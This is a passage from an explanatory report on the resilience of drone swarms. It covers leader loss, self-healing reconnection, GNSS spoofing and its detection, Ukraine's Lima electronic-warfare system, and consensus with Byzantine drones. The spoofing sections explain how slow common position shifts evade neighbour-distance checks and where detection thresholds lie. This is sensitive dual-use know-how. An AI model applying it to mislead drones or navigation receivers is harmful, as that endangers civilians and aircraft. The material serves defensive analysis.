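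A decentralised swarm can become dependent on a leader in a similar way. The drones may choose a temporary leader to assign tasks because this is quicker than getting every drone to agree. If the leader is lost, the others need time to detect the loss and choose another. If the swarm splits into groups that cannot communicate, each group may choose its own leader, and the leaders may give conflicting orders.

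Losing communication can also stop the swarm from doing its job. Huang and colleagues describe the swarm as three connected layers: the radios, the vehicles, and the equipment that does the work, such as cameras. Destroying a vehicle also removes its radio and equipment. Jamming removes links first, and the model counts a vehicle as failed when it has no links left. If a search at sea relies on one aircraft with a heat camera and that aircraft loses its links, the boats can still sail and exchange messages, but they no longer receive the survivors' locations.

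In a simulated mission with 1,000 points and five phases, Huang and colleagues found that disabling selected points reduced connectivity faster than disabling random ones. Disabling the 10% of points most critical to one phase cut that phase's connectivity score to about 0.75 and affected the other phases less. Disabling the points most critical to the whole mission reduced connectivity in all five phases. The score reflects how many alternative routes the network has, so 0.75 does not mean three-quarters of the vehicles were still connected.

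They then simulated 30 aircraft and 20 boats, with software that rearranged the links after an attack. Under further attack, the best new arrangement lost about 30% less connectivity than the average of those the software found. All of the new arrangements did better than no repair.

The simulation probably exaggerates how much targeted losses would harm a real swarm. Its 1,000-point network was designed with hubs, and its attacker could see the whole network in real time. The simulation also counted an isolated vehicle as failed, which is too pessimistic if the vehicle can finish its task alone.

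### How many drones can a swarm lose?

According to a comparison from August 2026, a decentralised swarm can tolerate losing up to 30% of its drones, and a centralised one 5%. Neither figure is a measured limit. The 30% rests largely on a simulation of 50 robots in which 30% failed partway through and the rest kept coordinating well. The researchers chose that level for their test, so the result does not show how many more failures the robots could have survived.

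The 5% is based on pre-programmed fleets, such as light shows, which do not reorganise when drones fail. A central controller that detects the loss and replans could do much better. The comparison combines two figures from separate sources in its own classification and does not test both kinds of swarm on the same mission.

A single percentage also doesn't show which drones are lost. A centrally controlled group of 100 may work well with 95 drones but stop if it loses only its controller. A decentralised chain of ten may split in two after losing 10% of its drones, and a ring of ten after losing 20%. Decentralisation removes the reliance on one controller, but how many losses a swarm can take still depends on its layout and on how many drones the job needs.

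### Swarms that reconnect themselves

A partitioned swarm can reconnect if its drones move back into range of each other. One approach identifies the critical drones in advance and sends a neighbour to replace any that is lost. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Damage-Aware Graph Learning for Resilient UAV Swarm Networks*, point out that this works poorly after heavy losses, since each replacement can leave a new gap for another drone to fill. Another approach sends every drone to a central meeting point. That usually reconnects the swarm, but it takes longer and leaves the drones bunched together, so they cover less ground.

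Lin and colleagues trained a neural network to find a short route for each surviving drone to reconnect the swarm. They simulated swarms of 20 to 1,000 drones with a radio range of 120 m, destroyed half the drones at random and repeated each test 50 times. Their method reconnected the swarm every time, taking an average of 5 seconds for swarms that started with 200 drones and 33 seconds for those that started with 1,000.

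The formula from Norrenbrock and colleagues helps explain why these swarms split. In the 200-drone test, drones averaged about eight neighbours at first, roughly the number needed to connect a random layout of that size. After half the drones were lost, the average fell to about four, but a random layout of 100 drones needs about seven to be connected.

*Coverage-Preserving Self-Healing in Partially Observable 3D UAV Swarm Networks* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested a related method on 8,000 simulated partitions, 3,000 in swarms that started with 200 drones and 5,000 in swarms that started with 400. The table compares this method with three earlier ones. The spread score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the drones covered the area more evenly afterwards.

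| Method | Failures in 3,000 smaller cases | Failures in 5,000 larger cases | Average steps, larger cases | Spread, larger cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiao and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 681 | 0.99 |
| CEN, a geometric method | 0 | 0 | 1,017 | 0.35 |
| GDR-TS, a learning method | 42 | 69 | 1,046 | 0.68 |
| SIDR, a distributed method | 2,386 | 5,000 | none reconnected | 0.95 |

SIDR, in which each surviving group moves as a unit, did worst. Its spread score was high mostly because the groups stayed apart. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, it also reconnected only 36% of the half-destroyed 200-drone swarms and 22% of the 1,000-drone swarms. The methods that reconnected every swarm had a great deal of information about the whole group, but these two studies do not show that distributed repair must fail.

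That information comes from a central source. Lin and colleagues assume that every drone reports its position to a satellite, which detects the losses and broadcasts them to the survivors. They also ignore transmission delays. Jiao and colleagues' method avoids sending positions, but it assumes that all survivors can still reach a ground station. The station works out which drones are missing, adjusts the neural network and broadcasts it to the drones, which calculate their own movements.

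The station uses lost contact and missing reports to work out which drones have been destroyed. A drone that loses contact with a neighbour reports that neighbour's number. The station then checks the other neighbours of each missing drone. If any of them haven't sent a report, it counts them as destroyed too. It repeats this step until it finds no more.

This works if every report arrives, but one missing report can cause a large error. Suppose a surviving drone next to the damaged area cannot reach the station. The station counts it as destroyed and moves on to its neighbours. Those deeper inside the healthy part of the swarm have lost no neighbours, so they have sent no report, and the station counts them as destroyed too. The error can spread through much of the healthy swarm in this way. Jamming that blocks the links to the ground could therefore make the repair fail.

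Both simulations also assume that drones communicate perfectly within a fixed range and can move straight to their new positions. Jiao and colleagues leave unreliable radio links, mixed types of drone and repeated damage for future work. A real enemy might attack again while the drones regroup, and drones that move to restore the network may have to abandon their task. The results are good evidence that software can find efficient ways to reconnect a swarm when it has the locations of the gaps, but much weaker evidence that a jammed swarm could find those gaps by itself.

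### The price of decentralisation

Wang, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems*, list the drawbacks of removing the central controller: extra messages, difficulties with synchronisation, slower agreement and possibly worse decisions. The number of messages can grow quickly with the size of the swarm. If one drone in a swarm of ten acts as a hub, and the other nine each send it a report and receive an order, one decision takes 18 messages. If all ten send separate reports to each other, it takes 90. For 100 drones, the figures are 198 and 9,900. Broadcasting reduces the number because one transmission can reach several neighbours, but drones further away still need another drone to relay the message.

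Relaying messages between drones takes time. In a ring of 100 drones, a message from one drone takes 50 steps to reach the opposite side. If each step takes a tenth of a second, the message arrives after five seconds, and a drone flying at 20 metres per second has moved 100 metres by then. Reaching agreement takes longer if the drones have to exchange several rounds of proposals.

Each drone has to act on what it knows, so two drones that see the same target may both go after it, or each may leave it to the other. If the swarm splits into two groups that can't communicate, each group may assume that the other has been destroyed and take over its tasks. Designers can prevent the groups from making conflicting decisions by requiring approval from a majority of the original swarm. But if a ring of ten drones loses two on opposite sides, it splits into two groups of four, and neither has the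 six votes needed to approve a decision.

Wang and colleagues compare decentralised decisions with those of a perfectly informed central controller. A ground station that jamming has cut off from half its drones lacks much of that information, so local decisions may be better. The drawbacks of decentralisation are easiest to justify when the link to the central controller is likely to fail and the drones can do useful work with only local information.

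### What usually stays central

Most groups of drones still have a central controller. *Innovation From Above* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes work on a decentralised mesh for civilian drones. The mesh should be more flexible and less vulnerable to interference than central control through mobile networks.

Even a swarm that makes its own decisions in flight needs someone to choose the objective, prepare the drones and launch them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes cargo drones that share a mission plan and take off one after another. An attack on the launch site can therefore stop every drone that has not yet taken off.

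Researchers often keep a ground station as well. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* lets attackers disrupt drones and links but assumes that the ground station is trustworthy. If the station makes no routine flight decisions, losing it need not bring down the drones already in the air, though they may still depend on it for a new objective if the original one no longer makes sense.

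## How can false navigation signals mislead a whole swarm?

Drones that lose contact with each other can only regroup if they know their correct positions, and most drones get their position from satellite navigation (GNSS), such as GPS. Someone who transmits a convincing imitation of the satellite signals, known as spoofing, can therefore change where the drones fly without interfering with their radio links.

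Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. The receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. It needs four satellites because it has four unknowns, the three coordinates of its position and the error of its own clock. A spoofer transmits signals in the same format with slightly different timing. Light travels 30 m in a ten-millionth of a second, so a timing change that small shifts the apparent distance to a satellite by 30 m.

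Real GPS signals are faint because the satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the ground. If a transmitter 20 km from a drone radiated the same power towards it as a satellite does, its signal would arrive a million times stronger. The format of civilian signals is also public, so that any manufacturer can build a receiver. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes GPS's vulnerability to its weak signals and open broadcasting. Most civilian receivers cannot check where a signal came from, so they accept any signal that has the right format and is strong enough.

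### Why a false position can be worse than none

When jamming blocks satellite signals, the receiver reports that it has no position, and the autopilot can switch to a camera or compass, or land. Successful spoofing makes the receiver report a normal-looking position, so nothing prompts the autopilot to switch. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026), Russian long-range weapons, including Shahed drones, can navigate in several ways but default to satellites whenever these are available. A convincing false signal would therefore keep them on satellite navigation.

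The autopilot then steers the drone off course by itself. Suppose a drone is on its route when a false signal moves its reported position 100 m to the east. The autopilot flies the drone 100 m west to correct the apparent error. The reported position is now back on the route, but the drone is 100 m west of it. The operator's map also shows the reported position, so nothing on it looks wrong.

Park and Yoo (2026) reproduced this in a simulated flight in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*. A slowly growing false shift moved one drone 5.6 m off course while its telemetry showed no displacement, and the autopilot's built-in alarm never went off.

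A drone misled by spoofing sends its wrong position to its neighbours, which use it to avoid collisions and divide up the work. Two drones can then collide even though their reported positions are a safe distance apart. If the false signal moves every drone by the same amount, they keep their spacing but arrive together at the wrong place.

### Comparing notes with the neighbours

Drones in a swarm can check their satellite-derived positions against one another, which a single drone cannot do. They can measure the distances between them without satellites, by timing short radio pulses. Software then compares these measurements with the distances calculated from the reported positions, and treats any drone whose position does not fit as unreliable.

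In this example, drone B is 100 m east of drone A, and drone C is 100 m north of A. The table shows what happens when a false signal moves only B's reported position 40 m east, and when it moves all three reported positions by the same amount.

| Pair | Measured distance | Calculated, only B shifted | Calculated, all shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 100 m | 140 m | 100 m |
| B and C | 141 m | 172 m | 141 m |
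| A and C | 100 m | 100 m | 100 m |

If only B has shifted, both of B's distances are wrong and the distance between A and C is right, so the software can identify B as the problem. With enough trustworthy neighbours, it can also calculate where B really is. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose such a method. It turns each mismatch into a probability of spoofing, then uses the most trusted neighbours to locate the suspect drone, although those neighbours get their own positions from GPS.

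If all three reported positions have shifted by the same amount, every calculated distance still matches its measurement. Suppose A and B are really at positions x₁ and x₂, and the false signal adds the same shift b to both. The difference between their reported positions is (x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂. The shift cancels out for every pair, so neither more accurate measurements nor more drones would reveal it. A hundred drones would provide 4,950 matching distances instead of three. The method relies on most drones reporting correct positions, but the false signal has given them all the same error.

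Producing such a shift is much harder than ordinary spoofing. A simple transmitter sends the same false signals to every receiver, so all the drones calculate roughly the same position. The distances between their reported positions fall to almost zero, and the comparison immediately exposes the attack. To preserve the formation, the attacker has to give each drone a different false position. Park and Yoo cite a mathematical analysis showing that a single transmitter can do this exactly for no more than nine receivers. With more than nine, it distorts the formation, which the drones can detect, so the attacker would need several coordinated transmitters.

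Even an imperfect shift can escape detection. Park and Yoo took the distortion measured in GNSS-WASP, an earlier spoofing experiment with real radio hardware, and scaled it down to drones flying 5 m apart. The distance comparison raised an alarm in only 7% of attacks, about the same as its false alarm rate. It detected attacks reliably only when the distortion was about 500 times greater. Park and Yoo assumed that the distortion shrinks in proportion to the spacing, which nobody has checked on a real swarm.

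### Testing the blind spot

In their main statistical tests, Park and Yoo simulated eight drones flying in a grid for 80 seconds. After 20 seconds, a false signal began shifting all the drones' reported positions in the same direction at a constant speed. The speeds were low, from 2 to 20 cm per second, because autopilots reject sudden jumps in position.

One defence they tested was a published cooperative detector, which looks for an arrangement of the drones that fits both the reported positions and the measured distances. They set it to raise a false alarm in 5% of normal flights, so about three flights in 60 should trigger an alarm even without an attack. It flagged 1 of 60 attacked flights, so it did no better than chance.

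They also compared four detectors by the probability that each gives an attacked flight a higher alarm score than a normal one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Two of the detectors use position anchors, which are position references that don't rely on satellite navigation, such as a camera that recognises landmarks or a fixed radio beacon. Half the drones had an anchor.

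| Detector | Shift of 2 cm/s | 5 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing distances | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Cooperative detector, simplified version | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Position anchors | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Position anchors and distances | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A faster shift made no difference to the detectors without anchors, as expected from the algebra, but detection with anchors was perfect at 5 cm/s and above.

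### Finding the true positions

A single anchor is enough to reveal a common shift, because the satellite position of the drone carrying it gradually moves away from the anchor's. Locating all the drones takes more anchors. The software first reconstructs the formation's shape from the measured distances, but these do not determine where the formation is, which way it faces, or whether the shape is a mirror image. Three anchored drones that are not in a straight line are enough to determine all of this, and the software can then use the shape to locate the other drones.

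Park and Yoo tested this on eight simulated drones running ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. Four of the drones had anchors. The false signal moved the group about 10.1 m off course, and in 20 runs no drone's built-in alarm went off. The method located the four drones without anchors with a median error of 0.39 m, and the four with anchors with a median error of 0.33 m.

A second test replaced the idealised anchors with software that looked for coloured landmarks in computer-generated camera images. When the false signal had moved the group 3.2 m, the median position error for the drones without anchors was 7 cm. The error rose sharply beyond about 4 m, as the landmarks started to leave the picture.

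### How slow is too slow to detect?

Anchors have errors of their own. A camera's match with its map, for example, may drift slowly, which hides an equally slow false signal. Suppose an anchor can drift by up to 1 cm/s. Over an 80-second flight, harmless drift alone can make the anchor disagree with the satellites by 80 cm, so the alarm threshold must be at least that high. In the worst case, the anchor drifts in the same direction as the false signal and hides another 80 cm. A false signal that starts after 20 seconds must therefore shift the positions by more than 160 cm in the remaining 60 seconds, or about 2.7 cm/s, to set off the alarm.

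The slowest detectable shift is 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T), where γ is the anchor's drift rate, T is the length of the flight and tₛ is the time when the attack starts. Here that equals 2.67γ. Park and Yoo measured 2.66γ + 1.3 cm/s. The extra 1.3 cm/s is consistent with random noise in the anchor's readings, and remains even if the anchor does not drift. With a drift of 1 cm/s, the slowest detectable shift is therefore about 4 cm/s.

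A shift just below 4 cm/s would move the swarm about 2.4 m in the remaining minute. That matters little when photographing a field but could be serious when landing on a small platform. The attacker can also vary the speed, and detection took 33 seconds instead of 6 when the false signal started very slowly and then accelerated. The formula applies only to this detector and to shifts at a constant speed, and the measurements cover just five drift rates.

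### When the anchors fail together

The detector uses the median disagreement among the anchored drones, so one faulty anchor has little effect, but several that fail together can move the median. In Park and Yoo's simulations, detection fell from 1.0 to 0.17 when anchors shared failures at a rate of 10%, a much sharper drop than independent failures caused. This is probably because joint failures also happen on normal flights, and avoiding constant false alarms then requires a threshold that most attacks don't reach.

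Anchors of the same type can easily fail for the same reason, such as fog, fresh snow or an outdated map in the case of cameras. If all the anchors then shift together, the software cannot determine whether they or the satellites are wrong. Adding one anchor of a different type allowed the software to identify which was wrong in all 40 trials.

An enemy might also tamper with the anchors. When a quarter of them gave false positions, the error was still only 0.31 m, but when half did, it rose to 2.27 m because the correct anchors no longer had a majority. Larger swarms also need more anchors. With only three anchors, the error for the drones furthest from them rose from 14.5 m in a swarm of 16 to 37.2 m in a swarm of 128.

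All of these results come from simulations, without real satellite signals or drones. The blind spot follows from the algebra and does not depend on how realistic the simulation was, but the accuracy of 0.39 m does. Park and Yoo assume that the attacker cannot falsify the measured distances or disrupt the drones' messages, and one central computer does the calculations, so jamming could stop this recovery too. The attack on 128 drones also assumed a perfect common shift, which nobody has demonstrated on a swarm of that size.

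### Lima

Ukraine's best-known system for misleading drones is Lima, a network of transmitters made by the company Cascade Systems and operated by a unit called Night Watch. During one attack on Kyiv, navigation apps on people's phones placed them in Peru, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NV's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026). One false signal can therefore affect thousands of receivers that have nothing else in common, including civilian receivers as well as the enemy's.

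A sudden jump to South America is more obvious than the subtle shift that Park and Yoo studied, and simple software could reject it. Texty.org.ua's *Як «Ліма» збиває ракети з курсу* (2026), based on a visit to the unit, describes Lima's signal as combining jamming, false coordinates and a cyberattack that delays the receiver's recovery. Drones that lose the satellite signal fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates their position from their own movements. Some then wander or circle until they run out of fuel or somebody shoots them down.

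In Trench Art's *Ukrainians Built a Jammer That Tells Russian Drones They're In Peru*, the commander of Night Watch, call sign Alchemist, describes an early deployment. In August 2023 the unit went to protect the Danube port of Reni, and a quarter of the Shaheds in the first attack got through. Wreckage showed that they had new receivers that used three satellite frequency bands instead of one. Once an upgraded Lima jammer covered all three, Alchemist said, the drones crashed in fields and lakes or drifted into Romania and Moldova. Because the drones all had the same receiver, engineers could examine a few wrecks and find a way to disrupt them all.

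Cascade says that Lima diverted more than 10,000 drones in the first three months of 2026, according to *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles* (Hubina, 2026). *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV* (Welsch, 2026) counted about 9,500 long-range drones in January and February, and a later issue implies that at least 5,700 more followed in March. If Cascade's figure is right, Lima diverted up to two-thirds of these drones. Interceptor drones accounted for about a third of the interceptions in February, which leaves very little for guns and missiles unless many drones were counted more than once. A drone could easily be counted twice if Lima sent it off course and a gun crew then shot it down.

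NV also reports that Lima stops 70–95% of radio-guided drones in its area. A Taiwanese account of the same Wall Street Journal report, *烏克蘭「夜間守望」Lima誘騙俄飛彈轉向 基輔導航定位成「秘魯」* (吳, 2026), attributes that range to an officer of Ukraine's drone forces who was describing electronic warfare in general. Radio-controlled drones depend on their command link, so the figure probably reflects jamming more than spoofing.

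### What does "locationally lost" mean?

Ukraine's air force used to list some Russian drones as "locationally lost". In the first week of July 2025, Russia launched 1,339 drones, according to Ukrainian data in OSW's *‘Shaheds’ hit Ukrainian recruitment centres. Day 1231 of the war*. Ukraine said it had shot down 669 (half) and listed another 444 (33%) as lost.

That 33% is not the success rate of spoofing, because the air force's category covers any tracked drone that disappears from radar, according to Romanenko (2024), *Russians increasingly deploy unidentified drones alongside Shaheds, Air Force reports*. As with the 2024 figures for "lost" drones, some may have broken down or run out of fuel, and the losses to electronic warfare include jamming.

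Many of the drones were cheap decoys, some with foam bodies, which sometimes crash without interference. In the largest attack of that week, Ukraine classed 330 of 539 drones as strike drones and the rest as imitations. Spoofing that brought down every decoy would save the defenders ammunition but directly protect few targets.

Jamming can also use up a drone's fuel. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, describe a Ukrainian unit that jams drones programmed to turn back when they lose their signal. When the jamming stops, the drone comes forward again, and the unit can repeat this until the drone runs out of fuel. The drone may then vanish from radar even though it never received a false position.

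The count may also leave out drones that spoofing misled. Alchemist complained to Trench Art that air defence crews took credit for drones that Lima had disrupted, and that analysts ignored those that fell in Romania or sank in a lake. Alchemist has an interest in a higher count, but a drone that was spoofed and then shot down would appear among the 669. Drones could also disappear from regional statistics if they crossed a region without hitting anything there, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026). The air force has since started tracking each drone along its whole route. The true number of spoofed drones could therefore be higher or lower than 444.

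More recent reports make the question harder to answer because they count drones stopped by electronic warfare together with those shot down. By late July 2025, Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces destroy 54 Russian UAVs* was quoting a single air force figure for drones "shot down/suppressed". The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian air defence intercepted over 5,300 aerial targets* also gives one combined figure for the attack of 2 July 2026, when Ukraine stopped 476 of almost 500 drones.

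Lima shows that one source of false signals can disrupt many drones at once, but none of this evidence tests the swarm defence described above. Russia's long-range drones mostly fly as a salvo, and there is no public evidence that they check each other by comparing their satellite positions with measured distances.

### Russia's antennas

Russia has responded mainly by adding elements to its null-steering antennas, which can block a spoofer near the ground just as they block a jammer. 吳 reports that the number of elements on some Russian drones and missiles rose from 4 to 8, then 16, then 32. According to the Kyiv Independent, a spoofer could once defeat such an antenna by having more transmitters within range than the antenna had elements, but Chinese developers found mathematical methods to overcome even that and sold them to Russia.

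*December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) gives 16-element antennas as one reason Shahed-type drones became more effective. About 3% of those launched in January and February 2025 hit something, compared with 17% in December. The antennas' share of the improvement is unknown because Russia made other changes in the same period. It attacked more targets near the front or the border, which shortened the flights, and fitted more drones with cameras and radio modems so that operators could steer them around defences. It also launched enough drones to exhaust the defenders.

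Night Watch says Lima can now prevent these antennas from recognising where the false signals come from. Maksym Skoretsky, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces, told the Kyiv Independent that nobody had previously suppressed 16- and 32-element antennas, especially at such distances. Night Watch also says it stopped 58 of 59 Kinzhal hypersonic missiles. The newspaper's reporter wrote that this seemed "too good to be true", but added that the air force had recorded a sharp fall in Kinzhal attacks. An upgrade called Lima Quant reportedly took three months to develop and uses new algorithms against the latest antennas.

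The figures for 2026 suggest that Ukraine's defences as a whole have improved. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII*, Welsch (2026) found that Ukraine intercepted 90% of long-range drones in June and that the drones' accuracy had declined unevenly since October. The drones still hit 485 objects in June. Interceptor drones became common over the same period, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement comes from Lima.

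Russia is also making its drones less dependent on satellites. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) reports that the jet-powered Geran-4 has cameras and can keep tracking its target on the final approach after losing contact with its operator. A false position could still mislead the drone on the way to the target, but would matter much less in the last few kilometres. The electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk in December 2026 that any advantage gained is temporary.

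### Which defences work against a common shift?

| Defence | Can it detect a slow shift of the whole swarm? | Can it give the true position? | What could defeat it in every drone at once? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing distances | No | Only if enough neighbours have correct positions | Any common shift |
| Signal authentication | Yes, if the signals are forged | Yes, if the real signals get through | Jamming, or re-sent copies of real signals |
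| Multi-element antenna | It may block the false signals | Yes, if the real signals get through | Many transmitters in different directions |
| Inertial check | Yes, down to about 1 cm/s in simulation | Only for a short time | A slower shift |
| Camera | Yes, above the detection floor | Yes, while it can recognise the ground | Fog, snow or an outdated map |

*Signal authentication* helps receivers detect forged signals. The satellite adds a code to its data that only the system's operator can produce and that a suitable receiver can verify. Military signals have long had such protection, and Europe's Galileo system has offered a version to civilian users since 2025. The code proves who produced the data but not when the signal left the satellite, so an attacker who records a genuine signal and re-sends it slightly late may still change the calculated position. Authentication also cannot restore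 a signal that jamming has drowned out. But if a receiver rejects a forgery and reports no position, the autopilot can at least switch to another method.

Better antennas can keep the real signals usable during an attack, so the mission can continue. Their size and cost matter more on a small quadcopter than on a Shahed.

*Inertial checks* are attractive because every drone with an autopilot already has motion sensors. The software predicts the drone's next position from its movements and compares it with the satellite position. Autopilots usually look for a large, sudden difference, which a slow shift never produces. Park and Yoo built a monitor that looks for small, persistent differences. It caught all 20 attacks at each speed from 2 to 20 cm/s and all 10 at 1 cm/s, but only 1 in 10 at 0.5 cm/s. It also raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 normal flights, but that sample is too small to give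 a reliable rate. The monitor analysed the data after the flights, so it has not yet been shown to warn a drone in time.

An alarm is useful only if the drone has another way to navigate, and motion sensors are accurate enough for only a short time. If a sensor overstates acceleration by a constant 0.01 m/s², the position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.01 × t² metres, which is 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten.

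Cameras can correct this error by matching the ground with a stored map, so they can serve as position anchors. They need light, clear air and recognisable ground, so they do not work over the sea or a snow-covered plain. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, concludes that no single alternative to GPS is sufficient in all conditions. It recommends that a drone use camera matching first, then the shape of the terrain, then variations in the Earth's magnetic field, and finally inertial navigation. Different drones in a swarm could also carry different anchors and share the results through the measured distances, provided the links between them still work.

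## What can one faulty or captured drone do to the rest?

When a drone crashes or loses its links, its neighbours can detect the lost signal and take over its work. A drone that keeps transmitting wrong information can do more damage, because the others act on what it sends. Engineers call this a Byzantine drone, after a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The cause may be a broken sensor, a software fault or capture by an enemy, and the other drones often cannot tell which. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) write in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* that a single Byzantine robot can disrupt the coordination of a whole swarm.

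A swarm with no central controller often has to agree on a number, such as a heading, a speed or the coordinates of a meeting point. A common method is *consensus*. Each drone sends its current value to its neighbours, replaces it with the average of its own value and theirs, and repeats this until all the values match. Each drone needs information only from its neighbours, so the method suits large groups.

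Suppose four drones start with the values 10, 12, 14 and 16, and each can communicate with all the others. If each averages all four values, they agree on 13 after one round. Suppose instead that a fifth drone is present from the start and sends 100 in every round, whatever it receives. Each of the original four then calculates (10 + 12 + 14 + 16 + 100) / 5 = 30.4. In the next round, each gets (4 × 30.4 + 100) / 5, or about 44.3. Each round moves them a fifth of the remaining distance to 100, so they pass 90 after ten rounds.

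The other drones converge on the false value because it is the only one that never changes. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) point out in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* that an attacker only needs to keep one drone's value constant. A compass stuck at one reading could have the same effect by accident.

### Discarding extreme values

The best-known defence is an algorithm called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). Designers first choose F, the number of Byzantine drones they want to tolerate. In each round, a drone looks at the values above its own and discards the F highest. It also discards the F lowest of the values below its own. If there are fewer than F on either side, it discards all of them. It then averages the remaining values with its own. With F = 1, the first round of the example goes like this:

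| Drone's own value | Discards | Averages | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 |
| 12 | 10 and 100 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 14 | 10 and 100 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |
| 16 | 10 and 100 | 12, 14, 16 | 14 |

In each following round, the drone at 13 moves closer to 14, and the others stay at 14. The Byzantine drone can keep sending 100 without moving them any further.

The Byzantine drone still moved the result away from the honest average of 13, because three drones discarded the genuine 10 along with the false 100. If it had sent 10 every time, the honest drones would have settled at about 11.8. W-MSR guarantees only that the final value lies between the lowest and highest honest starting values, here 10 and 16. That is fine for headings a few degrees apart, but less reassuring if the honest drones start far apart.

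The algorithm also discards correct information that only one drone has. If the fifth drone sent 100 because it had just seen the target there, the others would still ignore it. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) notes that at least F + 1 honest robots must observe a change independently before the swarm responds. Tolerating more Byzantine drones therefore makes a swarm slower to react to real events.

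### Why many links may not be enough

A drone that discards up to 2F values needs enough neighbours to have any left. To tolerate F Byzantine drones anywhere in the swarm, the network should be *(F+1, F+1)-robust*. This means that for any two groups of drones with no members in common, at least one of these conditions holds:

- Every drone in one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group.
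- Every drone in the other group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside it.
- The two groups together contain at least F + 1 drones that each have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group.

If a group has settled on one value and all the outside values are higher, each drone under the algorithm discards F of those values, so it needs F + 1 outside neighbours for one value to get through. If F + 1 drones in the group have that many outside neighbours, at least one must be honest, because at most F are faulty or captured, and it will respond to the outside value.

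Connectivity, the number of drones whose loss would split the network, doesn't measure this. Pirani and colleagues give an example that works with ten drones. The drones form two groups of five, and each drone is linked to the other four in its group and to one partner in the other group. Splitting this network requires the loss of five drones, so it copes well with breakdowns. But if one group starts with the value 0, the other starts with 1, and F = 1, each drone discards its partner's value because it is the only one that differs from its own. The groups therefore never agree, even though no drone is Byzantine.

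The network above also shows that a connectivity of 2F + 1 is not sufficient for W-MSR, contrary to what Wardega and colleagues write. For F = 1 that would be 3, and the network fails with 5.

Checking whether a large network is robust can take an impractical amount of computing because the number of possible groups grows quickly. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, offer a rule that each drone can check by counting its neighbours. W-MSR works if every honest drone always has a number of neighbours equal to at least half the size of the swarm plus F. Lee and Panagou also designed a flight controller to maintain that number without collisions, and tested it in simulation. The rule is simple but requires many links. In a swarm of 100 with F = 1, each drone needs 51 neighbours, which takes about 2,550 links in total. Keeping the same swarm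 connected after any two losses could take as few as 150.

Choosing the links carefully greatly reduces the number needed. Saulnier, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs*, divide the map so that every point belongs to the nearest robot, then link the robots whose areas touch. They prove that this network tolerates one Byzantine robot. For 100 robots it needs at most 294 links, although some of them may be too long for a small drone's radio. Also linking each robot to its neighbours' neighbours raises the tolerance to two.

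More links can also make a swarm more vulnerable to Byzantine robots. Saulnier and colleagues simulated 100 robots, two of them Byzantine, with F set to 1. With the basic network, the robots still agreed on a safe value, probably because no honest robot had both Byzantine robots as neighbours. With the extra links, the honest robots moved towards one of the false values. A designer who adds links to protect against jamming may therefore need to raise F too.

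*Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports tests of this type of defence on eight palm-sized Crazyflie drones, which flew through a narrow space and around obstacles while keeping enough links to remain robust. Four leaders sent out a colour and four followers had to match it. One follower was Byzantine, but the other three displayed the right colour in every test. However, 15 cameras tracked the drones' positions and a computer on the ground calculated their movements, so the drones depended on central equipment that a swarm in the field would not have.

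### What a signature proves

*Message authentication* lets a drone check who sent a message. The sender adds a signature, which is a code calculated from the message and the sender's secret key. The other drones check the signature with a matching public key. An outsider without a valid key cannot produce an acceptable signature, and if a relay changes a message, the signature becomes invalid. If the signed message includes the time, the receiver can also reject an old message that somebody has recorded and sent again.

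Signatures help against a drone that sends different values to different neighbours. If it signs two different positions for the same moment, any two neighbours that compare the messages have proof. Some researchers reserve the word Byzantine for this behaviour and call a drone malicious if it sends everyone the same false value. Without signatures, according to Pirani and colleagues, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the drones send conflicting messages, so a swarm of 100 could tolerate at most 33.

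But a signature does not show that the content is true. A drone with a faulty sensor signs its wrong readings correctly, and a signed 100 raises the average as much as an unsigned one. A captured drone still has its key, so Wardega and colleagues count every robot whose key the enemy has stolen as Byzantine. If the whole swarm shares one key, capturing a single drone lets the enemy send messages in any drone's name. Separate keys limit the enemy to one identity for each captured drone.

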